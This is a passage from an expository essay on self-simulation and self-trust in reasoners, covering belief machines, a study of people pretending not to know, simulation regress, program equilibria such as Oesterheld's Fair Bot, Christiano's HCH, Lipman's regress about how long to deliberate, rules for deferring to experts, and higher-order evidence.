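To compare what remains, they add a credulity constraint, under which a machine accepts every sentence it receives and never drops a belief. Even then, they can build a belief machine that no finite set of Konolige's rules can match. Its belief set is finite exactly when a certain Turing machine, determined by the sentence it has received, runs forever. If a finite set of rules produced the same beliefs, one could apply the rules until nothing new appeared and so list all the Turing machines that never halt, which is impossible. If one relaxes Konolige's requirements, for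 example by allowing infinitely many rules, every credulous machine that satisfies closure and commutativity has an equivalent deduction structure.

The practical difference may matter more. Few programs apply their rules exhaustively, because most have some way to choose the next step and decide when to stop. To use Konolige's model, a designer has to show that some set of rules, applied exhaustively, would have the same effect. With a belief machine, the designer only has to describe how the program responds to inputs and queries and then check the constraints.

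### People who pretend not to know

A program can find out what it would have concluded without some piece of information by starting a copy from S₀ and leaving that information out, but a person cannot set aside what they know in this way. Research on hindsight bias has found that people are poor at judging what they would have believed without knowing an outcome, even when experimenters tell them to correct for the bias.

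Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, tested whether people who know the solution to a game can play as they would have without knowing it. In the study, 500 adults played Battleship, looking for three hidden ships on a grid of 25 squares, and 501 played Hangman, guessing a hidden word letter by letter. Everyone played five ordinary games and five with the solution visible throughout, in which they earned a bonus for playing as if they could not see it. The two sets of games came in random order. The main results also hold when the analysis includes only each person's first set, so practice at the ordinary game does not explain them.

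The pretenders reproduced much of real play. In Battleship they took an average of 15.8 clicks, against 16.1 for real players. In Hangman they made about one more wrong guess per game than real players, but they knew which words would have been hard. Across words, the numbers of wrong guesses in pretended and real games had a rank correlation of 0.97. Even their wrong guesses tended to make sense given what they were pretending to know. For example, after hitting both squares of a two-square boat in Battleship, real players checked whether it was part of the three-square submarine 52% of the time if they had not yet sunk the submarine, and 4% of the time if they had. Pretenders did so 22% and 4% of the time, although they could see where every ship was.

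Pretenders also imitated the timing of real decisions. Like real players, they guessed faster when they were about to score a hit, slowed down just after one, and took longest when their uncertainty was neither very high nor very low.

Pretend games differed systematically from real ones. In Battleship, pretenders exaggerated how much faster hits were than misses, with a gap of 293 milliseconds compared with 109 in real games. In both experiments, the number of misses varied less from game to game, as if pretenders were aiming for a typical game. Pretenders also repeated similar sequences of guesses, and in Hangman they relied more on letters that are common in English, regardless of which letters had been revealed.

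The clearest failure came when players had to continue a half-finished game in which the hidden fruit read "\_A\_A\_A". Of those who did not know the answer, 90% guessed B or N, the missing letters in BANANA. So did 78% of pretenders who knew the answer was BANANA, but only 29% of those who knew it was PAPAYA, many of whom chose letters found in neither word. They seem to have realised that PAPAYA would be hard to guess and so avoided P, but failed to predict that someone who did not know the answer would think of BANANA at once.

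Other participants who watched replays could not tell pretended games from real ones, answering correctly 51% of the time in both Battleship and Hangman. A simple statistical classifier using three summary measures of play did better, with 72% accuracy in Battleship and 60% in Hangman.

Mazor and colleagues conclude that people run a simplified model of their own decision-making. This differs somewhat from the procedure that Kaplan and Schubert describe, in which the observer's actual machinery works on a reduced set of premises. Reasoning from an explicit theory also seems unlikely, because it would hardly produce the right pattern of pauses. The main rival explanation is that players ignored the solution and then simply played. But if they had suppressed their knowledge imperfectly, their games would probably have been noisier than real ones, and they were more uniform. The results also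 hold without the 42 players who mentioned suppression when asked how they had done the task, though the researchers say they cannot fully rule out suppression.

If they are right, a person's answer to "what would I have concluded without knowing this?" depends on how good their self-model is. The soundness proof does not cover this case, because it requires the simulated machine to be functionally identical to the real one. The players were accurate about broad features of their behaviour and least accurate about what would have occurred to them, and people may have the same weakness when they test their own arguments. The evidence comes from two simple games with a limited set of moves, and it is unknown how well people simulate themselves in a longer argument.

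### What the copy's agreement establishes

Even under ideal conditions, running an exact copy shows only what a machine would believe, not whether the belief is true. Kaplan and Schubert's theorem concerns what the machine α believes, and their model allows those beliefs to be false. A machine's beliefs are guaranteed to be true only if it never answers yes to anything but tautologies, statements that are true by logic alone. Other machines have only true beliefs if the agent gives them only true sentences and they make only sound inferences. Running a copy on the same premises doesn't test whether the premises are true or the inferences are sound.

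Suppose the trading program has confused the ship in the contract with a faster one of the same name. Its copy receives the same mistaken premise and signs too. If the program instead reasons badly, for example by treating summer voyages as typical of the whole year, the copy does the same. A deterministic program that knows its copy shares its premises and reasoning can predict before the run that the copy will agree, so the agreement is no reason to raise its credence that the ship will dock in time. This leaves open whether the program should ever defer to a copy by adopting the copy's credence as its own.

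The program can learn more by changing what it gives the copy. It can leave out the weather reports to see whether the conclusion depends on them, or remove its own desire to trade from the premises. It can also keep the form of the argument and substitute a different ship. If the copy then signs for a ship that has already sunk, the argument contains a mistake, although the run does not show which step is wrong.

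## How a simulation that contains its own simulator can end

So far the copy has only had to evaluate an argument. If it is a full copy of the trading program and receives the same offer, it starts a copy of its own, which does the same, and no copy ever reaches an answer.

We can prove this by counting steps. Suppose that a deterministic program P, on input x, runs itself in full on x, waits for the output and then finishes. Let T be the number of steps that P takes on x. The inner run is also a run of P on x, so simulating it takes at least T steps, and P needs at least one more to start it. Therefore

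T ≥ T + 1

No finite number satisfies this, so P never finishes.

P runs forever no matter what it was going to do with the output. The program in Fenner's exercise runs itself to do the opposite, but a program that runs itself to do the same thing also runs forever. Faster hardware does not help, because T is measured in steps, not seconds. Even if each copy ran twice as fast as the one above it, no innermost copy would exist to produce the first answer.

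The proof applies only to a program that runs itself in full on the same input. A program can still run part of itself, run itself on a smaller input as the factorial program does, or in some cases prove what its output will be without running itself. Wolpert's computer is not an exception to the proof, because by the time it finishes calculating a state, it has already passed through that state.

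The same regress appears when two programs simulate each other. Suppose the broker also has a program, and each program runs the other in full before deciding. If the trading program takes a steps and the broker's takes b, then a ≥ b + 1 and b ≥ a + 1, so a ≥ a + 2. No finite number satisfies this, so again neither program can finish. If only the trading program simulates, b can be any finite number and a has to be larger. To end the regress, some run has to decide without fully simulating the other program.

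### Giving each copy a smaller budget

One way to guarantee that the simulation ends is to give each copy a smaller budget than the run that starts it. The trading program could take a number n along with the offer. If n is above 0, it starts a copy with n − 1 and uses the result. If n is 0, it decides by a fixed rule, such as signing whenever the expected utility is positive. With n = 10, there are ten copies below the original, and the last one uses the fixed rule.

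But the copy now has a different input, so it is no longer an exact model of the original. If each run adopts the result from the run below, all eleven agree, but only because they repeat the fixed rule's answer. Suppose instead that each run does the opposite of the run below. If the copy with budget 0 signs, the copy with budget 1 refuses, the copy with budget 2 signs, and so on. Every run then has a wrong model of itself. Most programs would fall between these extremes. The original cannot check its model by comparing the copy's answer with its own, because it does not have its own answer yet.

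A known limit on the number of levels causes a further problem when agents use simulation to decide whether to cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Oesterheld (2022) uses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, a player's payoffs are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
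|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting pays 1 more, so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 instead of 3.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* considers a device that first shows both players a simulation of themselves playing this game. If the simulated players don't have one, the real players still defect. They know that they are real, because they have seen a simulation, and that their choices can no longer affect each other.

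Adding more levels of simulation, up to a known maximum, does not change this. Players who have watched the maximum number of simulations know they are real, and defect. Players one level down can work this out and have nothing to gain by cooperating, so they defect too. The same reasoning applies at every level below. This is the usual argument for defection when players repeat the game a known number of times. The paper proves that joint simulation with a limited budget is equivalent to a finitely repeated game in which only the last round counts.

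### Stopping at random

In 1984, the economist Preston McAfee described a way for programs to cooperate in this game. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code and then chooses for its player. McAfee's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3, and neither could do better by submitting a different program, which makes the pair a "program equilibrium". McAfee's program does not have to simulate anything, but it defects against a program that behaves exactly as it does if their texts differ by even one space.

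It would be more robust to respond to what the other program does. A program could run its opponent against itself and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by adding a small probability, ε, of cooperating without looking:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program against this one and copy its choice
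```

The program is called the ε-grounded Fair Bot. When it plays against itself, each run has probability ε of ending the chain, so the probability that the chain is still going after n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The run that ends the chain cooperates, and each run above it copies the one below, up to the original. The Fair Bot therefore cooperates with itself with probability 1.

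The average number of runs, N, follows from a short equation. There is always one run, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same average length:

N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, so N = 1/ε

For ε = 0.05, this gives 20 runs, counting the original. The number varies a lot, and about 0.6% of chains are longer than 100 runs.

The step-counting proof does not apply because the random draws are part of the program's input, and every run makes new ones. Oesterheld's formal version of the program takes an endless string of random bits as an extra input. If an inner run received the same bits as the outer run, it would be the same program on the same input, and would run forever unless the first draw made it cooperate. Because each run makes new draws, simulating an opponent that randomizes produces an action the opponent might take, which may differ from the one it does take.

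Against a program that always defects, the Fair Bot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise defects. With ε = 0.05, the Fair Bot gets 0.95 on average and the defector gets 1.15, but the defector would have got 3 by cooperating.

We can use the payoffs to find out how large ε can be before defecting pays. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q. The Fair Bot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In this game, the other player's cooperation is worth 3 and one's own defection is worth 1, so the opponent's expected payoff is

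3(ε + (1 − ε)q) + (1 − q)

Raising q by a small amount adds 3(1 − ε) times that amount to the payoff and subtracts the amount itself. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, that is, when ε ≤ 2/3. Oesterheld gives the same limit for two Fair Bots to be in equilibrium. Their values of ε may differ, and one may be 0, since the other bot will still end the chain.

With a small ε, the Fair Bot loses less against defectors, but the chain of simulations is longer. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Filan suggests that much of this back-and-forth is wasted, and Oesterheld agrees. A clever compiler could detect that the opponent is another Fair Bot and that every possible chain ends in cooperation, and then skip the simulations. The Fair Bot also cooperates with programs that search for a proof that their opponent will cooperate.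 *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) develops this method, which rests on Löb's theorem.

The Fair Bot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would give it a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Oesterheld is not sure that this is a mistake. The opponent's author might have chosen it at random from a list in which the first program always cooperates and each later one cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with the one before it. A program that defects against the first would then lose the cooperation of the second. This reason to cooperate does not apply to a rock that has "cooperate" written on it.

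### Joint simulation and games with more players

Two Fair Bots each run a separate chain of simulations, so they may see different things. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* studies a device that shows both players the same chain. The simulated players have the device too, so the simulations nest until one fails to start. If each attempt has a 1% chance of failing, there are 99 nested simulations on average. The players at the deepest level choose first, and the players above watch and then choose. Only the real players' choices count.

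Suppose both players cooperate unless they have watched a simulation in which someone defected. A player who has seen only cooperation and cannot tell whether it is simulated has a 1% chance of being real. If it is real, defecting gains 1. If it is simulated, every player at the levels above it will see the defection and defect, so its real counterpart will get 1 instead of 3. Defecting therefore has an expected gain of 0.01 and an expected loss of 1.98.

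The paper proves that this arrangement is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, with the deepest simulation as the first round. Results about repeated games therefore carry over, including unwelcome ones such as extortion. For example, one player can defect whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10 and threaten further defection unless the other cooperates anyway.

With three players, separate simulations can run forever even if each program stops at once with probability ε. If each program that does not stop simulates both of the others, each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.9 for ε = 0.05, so the runs usually multiply faster than they end. The probability h that the whole process halts satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h², because either the program stops at once or both of its simulations have to halt. For ε = 0.05, the relevant solution is about 0.053, so the programs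 reach a decision only about 5% of the time.

Simulating only one of the other players, chosen at random, would stop the number of simulations from multiplying, but it can make it unclear who is to blame. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game in which player 1 has to punish whichever of players 2 and 3 defects first. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may have been punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation.

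Their solution uses an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 that all the programs can read. A program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates every program, including itself, with one or more numbers removed from the front of the sequence. If the count is 3, the simulated programs have counts of 2, 1 and 0. Each further level has a lower count, so the nesting ends. A program cannot determine how many levels are above it, so players cannot reason back from a known last level.

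With shared random numbers, these programs can achieve in equilibrium any combination of payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit it to by punishing it. Without shared random numbers, programs that work only by simulation cannot achieve every outcome that is possible when programs compare texts.

Oesterheld explains part of the reason to Filan with an example in which a player called Alice occasionally defects, based on private random draws. The other two players simulate her separately, so one may see a defection while the other sees none. If punishing her takes both of them, she may go unpunished. Cooper and colleagues show that this difficulty disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Their three-player example meets this condition, so the programs can cooperate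 there even without shared random numbers. Researchers don't yet know which outcomes simulation can achieve in general. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to games with more than two players, who also have private information that their programs can disclose under certain conditions.

### Splitting the task among copies

A copy can do just part of the original's task. The trading program could ask one sub-agent about the weather and another about the ship's earlier voyages, then combine their answers. Their inputs differ from the original's, so the step-counting proof does not apply. The process still has to stop, and it will not if a sub-agent can pass on the same question it received.

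*Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes an unlimited version of this with a person in place of the program. She has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would with access to the machine. In effect, she can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. The name is also recursive, since HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano considers HCH the best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", but also "a pretty problematic model".

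The definition has no lowest level, so if everyone consults a copy before answering, nobody ever answers. A commenter on Christiano's essay, cousin_it, points out that HCH is a fixed point, an assignment of answers that stays the same when the system is run on those answers. There may be many fixed points, some of them strange, so the definition may fit several different machines. For example, the machine might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes the person who reads it into giving the same answer, and it would then be imitating her correctly. If we limit the number of levels, the lowest copies have to answer without help, and their answers determine the rest.

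Even with a limit, errors can add up. Suppose each copy asks two questions and there are three levels below the first person. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 copies, counting her. If each does its own part correctly 95% of the time, errors are independent, and the final answer is right only if every part is, then the probability of a right answer is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

With one more level, there are 31 copies and the probability falls to about 0.20. For the whole simulation to be right 95% of the time with 15 copies, each copy would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

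Copies can also check one another. Suppose three copies do each of the 15 parts, and the majority answer goes to the next level. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong on any given part only about 0.7% of the time, and the probability that the whole result is right rises from 46% to about 90%.

But copies are especially likely to make the same mistakes. Three runs of a deterministic program on the same question always agree, so with a vote among them the whole is still right only 46% of the time. Suppose instead that each copy has a 5% chance of getting each part wrong, made up of a 4% chance of a mistake that all three share and a small chance of an independent error. The vote then removes most of the independent errors but none of the shared ones, and the whole is right about 54% of the time.

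Without checking, the chance that all 15 parts are right is higher than 46% if their mistakes tend to occur together, because more of the mistakes then fall in the same attempts. The benefit of voting, however, depends on the three copies of each part making different mistakes.

The copies could get different evidence or use different methods, or one copy could look for a flaw in another's argument instead of answering the question again. Such checking may help if flaws are easier to spot than to avoid, but it would not help against cousin_it's universal answer, because the checker has to read the answer too.

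### Deciding how long to deliberate

Every extra level or check takes time, so the trading program also has to decide how much checking is worthwhile. That decision also takes time, so the program could deliberate about how long to spend on it, and so on. The statistician Leonard Savage raised the underlying problem in 1967. Expected utility theory, applied strictly, requires a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

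Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, describes an agent choosing between two actions. One pays $100. The other pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and $200 if it is not. The agent has all the information it needs to work out which action is better, but has not done the calculation. Lipman treats the agent as uncertain between two states of the world, one of which is logically impossible, and treats calculation as a way of ruling out the impossible state.

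Suppose the agent's credence that the number is prime is 0.25. Without calculating, its best choice is the second action, which is worth $150 on average. If it first finds out whether the number is prime, it can expect 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 200 = 175 dollars, so the calculation is worth up to $25. But the agent may not know whether the calculation will cost $5 or $50. It could investigate that too, at a further cost that it may not know either.

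Lipman builds the agent's options in levels. He starts with its actions and adds every procedure for resolving its uncertainty about them. The agent may be uncertain about these procedures too, so he adds procedures for resolving that uncertainty, and so on. He then asks whether there is a fixed point, which here is a set of options that already contains every available way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about those options.

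The finite levels are generally not enough. A procedure could calculate something about the uncertainty at one level, then about the new uncertainty at the next, and so on without end. No finite level contains this procedure, but it becomes an option once all the finite levels are in place. Lipman therefore continues the sequence using infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers, and proves that it eventually reaches a level with nothing new to add. The proof requires a limit, which may itself be infinite, on how many separate sources of uncertainty a single calculation can draw on. Without any restriction on calculations, there would be at least as many procedures as there are sets of possible states, and therefore always more procedures than states to describe the agent's uncertainty about them.

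Lipman argues that at the fixed point, the agent must choose whichever option seems best to it. It has no further decision to make about how to decide, because the options already include every way of improving the decision. Economists can therefore model an agent as choosing the procedure it considers best, even when its reasoning is limited. Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* discusses the same regress as part of a challenge to the idea that optimizing is sufficient for rationality.

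The trading program could not use the theorem to decide how long to deliberate. The economist, not the agent, goes through the levels, and the proof shows that a suitable set of options exists but not how to construct it. The theorem also takes the agent's first impressions of its options as given, however mistaken they are. In practice, the program can end the regress at any moment by acting on what seems best so far. According to Lipman, it will still be uncertain about something when it acts, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

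## Deferring to a reasoner that is unsure of its own beliefs

The trading program gets no new credence to adopt by running an exact copy of itself on the same premises, because it can predict the copy's answer. A second reasoner is more useful if it has some advantage. The program might have one minute to answer the broker and access to a copy that has already spent an hour on the question. Or it might ask what an idealized version of itself, one that handled its evidence without mistakes, would believe about the ship. To defer to another reasoner is to adopt its credence after learning what that credence is. Philosophers call the reasoner deferred to "the expert", whether or not it is a person.

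Write Cr for the program's credences, and p for a complete set of credences that the expert might have. The simple rule of deference is that, for every claim H,

Cr(H | the expert's credences are p) = p(H)

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Elga gives the example of his local weather forecaster. His probability for rain, given that hers is 60%, is also 60%. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar rule for deferring to one's future self, called the reflection principle. Spohn (2023) remarks that this principle is now well known to hold only under restrictions. If the program does not know the expert's credences, the rule makes its own credence a weighted average of those the expert might have. For example, if it assigns equal probability to the expert's credence in rain being 70% or 90%, its own credence should be 80%.

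The rule works only for an expert that is certain of its own credences. To prove this, let H be the claim that the expert's credences are p. The left side is then the probability of a claim given that very claim, which is 1, so

1 = p(the expert's credences are p)

Every p that the program considers possible must therefore assign probability 1 to p being the expert's probability function. An expert without this certainty is called "modest", and the program cannot follow the simple rule if it thinks the expert might be modest.

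A copy can be modest because it has not worked out everything it believes, but an idealized reasoner can be modest too. Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, describes Bill, a perfectly rational pilot. Ground control warns Bill of a 99% chance that his air will soon be short of oxygen, which would make his credences slightly irrational without his noticing. By luck, the air stays normal, and so does Bill's reasoning. Bill should still doubt that his reasoning is perfect, because certainty would mean ignoring a credible warning. The ideal credences for someone in his situation therefore include some doubt about which credences are ideal.

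### The unmarked clock

Timothy Williamson's example of an unmarked clock makes the conflict easier to see. Elga adapted it, as did Christensen (2010) in *Rational Reflection*. The clock's minute hand jumps from one minute to the next, and a viewer some distance away can see roughly where it points. In a simple version, the ideal viewer gives probability 1/2 to the hand's true position and 1/4 to each neighbouring minute, so if the hand is at 21, she gives 1/2 to 21 and 1/4 each to 20 and 22.

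Suppose she also knows this rule. She then knows that 1/2 is the ideal credence in 21 only if the hand is at 21. So, given that 1/2 is ideal, she should be certain that the hand is at 21, but under the simple rule her credence should be 1/2.

Her credences can look irrational even without the rule. She thinks the ideal credence that the hand is at 21 is 1/2 if it is there and 1/4 if it is at 20 or 22. So she is certain that her own credence of 1/2 is not too low, and she thinks it has an even chance of being too high. The average of the two possible ideal credences is only 3/8.

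Elga compares the clock viewer with Pangloss, who is 99% confident that some peace talks will succeed but knows that he is often too optimistic and never too pessimistic. Suppose Pangloss thinks the ideal credence is either 99% or 66%. Learning that it was 66% would tell him nothing else about the talks, so his credence should then fall to about 66%. His mistake is that he would remain almost certain. Learning the ideal credence in 21 would tell the clock viewer whether the hand was at 21. If she learned that it was 1/4, she would know that the hand was at 20 or 22, so her credence in 21 would fall to 0. If she learned that it was 1/2, her credence would rise to 1. She considers these two possibilities equally likely, so her present credence of 1/2 is exactly right.

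*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that Christensen and Elga misuse the example, because an ideal agent should be subject to random errors but not systematic ones. But the general proof does not use the clock example, so the simple rule still fails for an expert like Bill even if the objection is right.

### Telling the expert what its credences are

Elga's repair is to give the expert the information that the program is assuming:

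Cr(H | the expert's credences are p) = p(H | the expert's credences are p)

He explains the change, which follows earlier work by Hall on objective chance, with a panel of supposed experts called Cassandra, Merlin and Sherlock. Suppose we want a credence in rain on the assumption that Sherlock is the true expert and that many people will carry umbrellas tomorrow. We should use the credence Sherlock would have if he knew about the umbrellas, not his present credence, since he may not know about them. He may not know that he is the true expert either, so we should suppose he knows that too.

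When H is the claim that the expert's credences are p, both sides now equal 1, even if the expert is modest. The clock viewer also satisfies the repaired rule, because once she learns which credences are ideal, she knows where the hand is.

But Elga's rule is too weak to identify an expert worth consulting. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an expert that always gives the false outcome the higher credence. Suppose the trading program gives equal credence to the ship docking in time and not docking in time. The expert's credence that it will dock is 0.2 if it will and 0.8 if it won't. Learning the expert's credence would tell both the program and the expert what will happen. They would then agree, so the program satisfies Elga's rule. But if the program lets this expert bet on the ship at even odds, the expert will always lose. Dorst and colleagues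 accept that deference requires Elga's rule but deny that following it is enough, because it puts almost no constraint on what the program thinks of the expert's credences before the expert learns them.

### Letting the expert decide

They propose a stronger condition, which they call total trust. Let X be any quantity with a numerical value, such as the profit on a contract, and let t be any number. Then the program's own estimate of X must satisfy

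E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

An estimate here is a probability-weighted average, as in expected utility. A modest expert may be unsure that its own estimate is high, and learning that it is should normally raise the estimate further. The program can therefore raise its own estimate above the threshold when it learns that the expert's is above it, without matching the expert's estimate exactly.

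Dorst and colleagues prove that the program totally trusts the expert exactly when, for any fixed set of options, it expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by picking an option itself. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

Suppose an expert's credence that a ship will dock in time is 0.9 if it will and 0.2 if it won't. Signing a contract gains $60 if the ship docks in time and loses $40 if it doesn't, so the expert signs if its credence is above 0.4. A program with a credence of 0.5 expects to gain $10 by signing on its own. If it lets the expert decide, it expects to gain $30, because the expert signs only when the ship will dock in time. This expert is modest, and the program would not copy its credence, because learning that the credence was 0.9 would make the program certain that the ship would dock in time.

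The condition has to cover quantities as well as claims. Dorst and colleagues give a case with three possible states of the world in which a program trusts the expert's credence in every claim, including its conditional credences. A gamble gains 29 in one state and loses 3 or 13 in the others. Whatever the expert's credences are, it will expect to gain at least 0.3 and accept the gamble, while the program expects to lose 0.26.

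The clock viewer also fails the test. Suppose the program cannot see the clock and gives equal credence to all 60 positions. It can let the viewer choose between a sure $30 and a gamble that pays $100 if the hand is exactly one minute from 21, pays nothing if it is at 21, and costs $100 if it is anywhere else. With the hand at 21, the viewer gives 1/4 to each winning position and values the gamble at $50. With the hand at 20, she gives 1/2 to 20, 1/4 to 21 and 1/4 to 19, so its value to her is

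1/2 × 100 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−100) = 25

The value is the same when the hand is at 22 and negative everywhere else. She therefore takes the gamble only when the hand is at 21, where it pays nothing. The program would do better to take the $30 every time.

A further theorem by Dorst and colleagues explains the failure. Every set of credences the expert might have must be an average of the set it would become after learning that it is the expert's and the other sets to which it gives some probability. The program's credences must be an average of all the sets the expert might have. When the hand is at 21, the viewer rules out 19, but she thinks the ideal credences may be those of a viewer with the hand at 20, who gives 1/4 to 19. An average that included those credences would not rule out 19. The credences of a viewer with the hand at 22 cause the same problem for 23. A viewer who gave 1/2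 to the true position and divided the rest equally among the other 59 would meet the theorem's condition.

Elga argues that the original viewer's credences are rational for someone with her eyesight. If he is right, the program should not always let a reasoner decide everything, even if that reasoner is perfectly rational and has more evidence than the program.

A reasoner can also defer to an expert on only some questions. Total trust about a single quantity is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimate of it to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if every reasoner expects its own estimate to score better on it than any other particular estimate. The trading program could therefore trust a sub-agent about the weather and nothing else. *Local Trust* describes a case in which Alice is overconfident when she is 75% sure of something,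 but letting her decide is still better than deciding for oneself.

### Evidence that one's own reasoning is faulty

So far, the program has had accurate information about how the expert's credences relate to the truth. It may also receive evidence about its own reliability, such as evidence that a fault has affected its calculations. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) distinguishes it from ordinary new evidence, such as an updated weather forecast, which may require a change of belief but does not suggest that the earlier belief was irrational.

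*Rational Reflection* describes a pilot flying alone who works out that there is plenty of fuel to reach a more distant airstrip. The pilot then notices that the altimeter reads 10,825 feet. Above about 10,000 feet, a lack of oxygen can impair judgement while the person feels fine. Christensen argues that it would be grossly irrational for the pilot to remain as confident as before, even though the altitude is not evidence about the fuel. This holds even if the altimeter is broken and the pilot's reasoning was perfect. Repeating the calculation would not settle the matter, because any impairment would affect the second attempt too.

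Doubt about one's reasoning is not always a reason to change one's beliefs. Ava is 70% confident that the next US president will be a Democrat, but doubts that this is exactly what her evidence supports. Since she has no reason to think her credence is too high rather than too low, she can keep it. Brayden, a Republican, has the same credence, but he learns that he almost always overestimates the probability of outcomes he dislikes. Christensen thinks Brayden should lower his credence.

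Lowering confidence can violate the laws of probability. Suppose a student correctly solves a logic puzzle, then hears that someone may have given her a drug that impairs logical reasoning. She remains certain of the premises but becomes less confident of the conclusion. Her credences now break the laws of probability because a conclusion cannot be less probable than the premises that entail it. Christensen accepts that the most rational response to such evidence can violate an ideal of good reasoning.

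In *Logical Akrasia*, Andersen (2024) uses an example by Sophie Horowitz to compare the main positions. Sam, a detective who has been up all night, correctly concludes from his evidence that Lucy is the thief. His partner points out that nine of the last ten times he reasoned late at night, his reasoning was sloppy, and that he was almost always wrong about what the evidence supported. Sam has good reason to believe her.

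On a conciliatory view, such as the one Christensen defends for the pilot, Sam should become less confident both that Lucy is guilty and that his evidence shows it. On a steadfast view, he should keep both beliefs, because he assessed the evidence correctly and the warning happens to be misleading. The steadfast view correctly separates what the evidence supports from what Sam has been told about himself. But Sam would feel just as sure on one of his bad nights, so he cannot use the correctness of his reasoning to decide whether to ignore the warning.

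A conciliatory Sam also faces a difficulty, because he has to judge how much weight to give his partner's warning while he is just as tired. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's *Higher‐Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014) argues that in some cases of this kind the correct rules conflict, requiring a person both to believe a claim and to suspend judgement about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* also raises the possibility that incompatible norms apply to a pilot who may be short of oxygen.

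### Believing against one's own standards

Sam could also remain confident that Lucy is guilty while believing that his evidence probably does not support this. Williamson, Lasonen-Aarnio and others hold that this can be rational. Andersen illustrates the view with Beth, who works through a long proof without a mistake but knows that people often make mistakes in proofs of this length. On this view, she can rationally be highly confident of the conclusion while believing that her reasoning probably does not support it.

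Epistemic akrasia, named after the Greek word for weakness of will, is believing something while also believing that one's evidence does not support it or that the belief is irrational. Elga shows how odd this sounds in conversation with an imagined speaker, Joe, who is certain that the rational credence in rain tomorrow is 99%. Joe mentions the storm clouds, the low pressure and the month of daily rain, but when asked whether it will rain, he says no. Sam's case is less extreme, but if he keeps both beliefs, he has to think that he probably reached the truth by luck.

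The philosopher Michael Titelbaum defends the principle that no situation rationally permits both an attitude and the belief that the attitude is rationally forbidden. In *Disagreement, Drugs, etc.*, Christensen (2016) is less sure that this combination, called akrasia, is always a fault. He compares two general models of how people should respond to evidence about their reliability, and finds that the more promising one makes akrasia more common than philosophers sometimes suppose. He suggests that this might not be bad.

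Andersen describes a similar conflict in logic. Someone is logically akratic if they rely on a logical principle that their own theory does not endorse. Intuitionist logicians, for example, reject the law that every statement is either true or not true, but the usual proofs about their logic rely on that law. They could end the conflict by adopting classical logic or finding other proofs.

The conflict is harder to escape in arithmetic. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. But anyone who uses these axioms to separate truths from falsehoods relies on their consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement. We can add "Peano Arithmetic is consistent" as an axiom, but the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency either, and the same is true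 however many times we repeat the step. Andersen concludes that we must either be agnostic about whether arithmetic is consistent or accept a kind of akrasia.

This kind is milder than Joe's. Peano Arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, but it also does not prove that it is inconsistent or that nobody should believe in its consistency. To make this a case of ordinary epistemic akrasia, Andersen has to add the premise that one may believe a logical principle only if Peano Arithmetic proves it. He suggests replacing this premise with a weaker one, that one's wider practice of reasoning should be able to justify the belief. That seems the better standard, because nobody could meet the stricter one. But the weaker standard would not satisfy an agent that acts only on what it can prove, and self-trust is a more serious problem for such an agent.

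### Using flawed reasoning to find its flaws

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky approaches self-doubt by asking how he would design a brain he expected to have some non-fatal flaws. He would have it spend most of its time thinking about the world, and some using the same flawed reasoning to study how well that reasoning works. It would study its own mind and other people's the way it studied anything else, by predicting how accurate each would be, recording the results, and correcting any known bias in its estimates.

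For example, the trading program might find that only 70 of 100 contracts it was 90% confident in paid out. The next time its reasoning gives 90%, its credence should be about 70%, unless it knows of a relevant difference between the new case and the earlier ones. If a contract costs $80 and pays $100, this correction changes an expected gain of $10 into an expected loss of $10. The program uses its own arithmetic to make the correction, but it does not need to assume that all its reasoning is sound.

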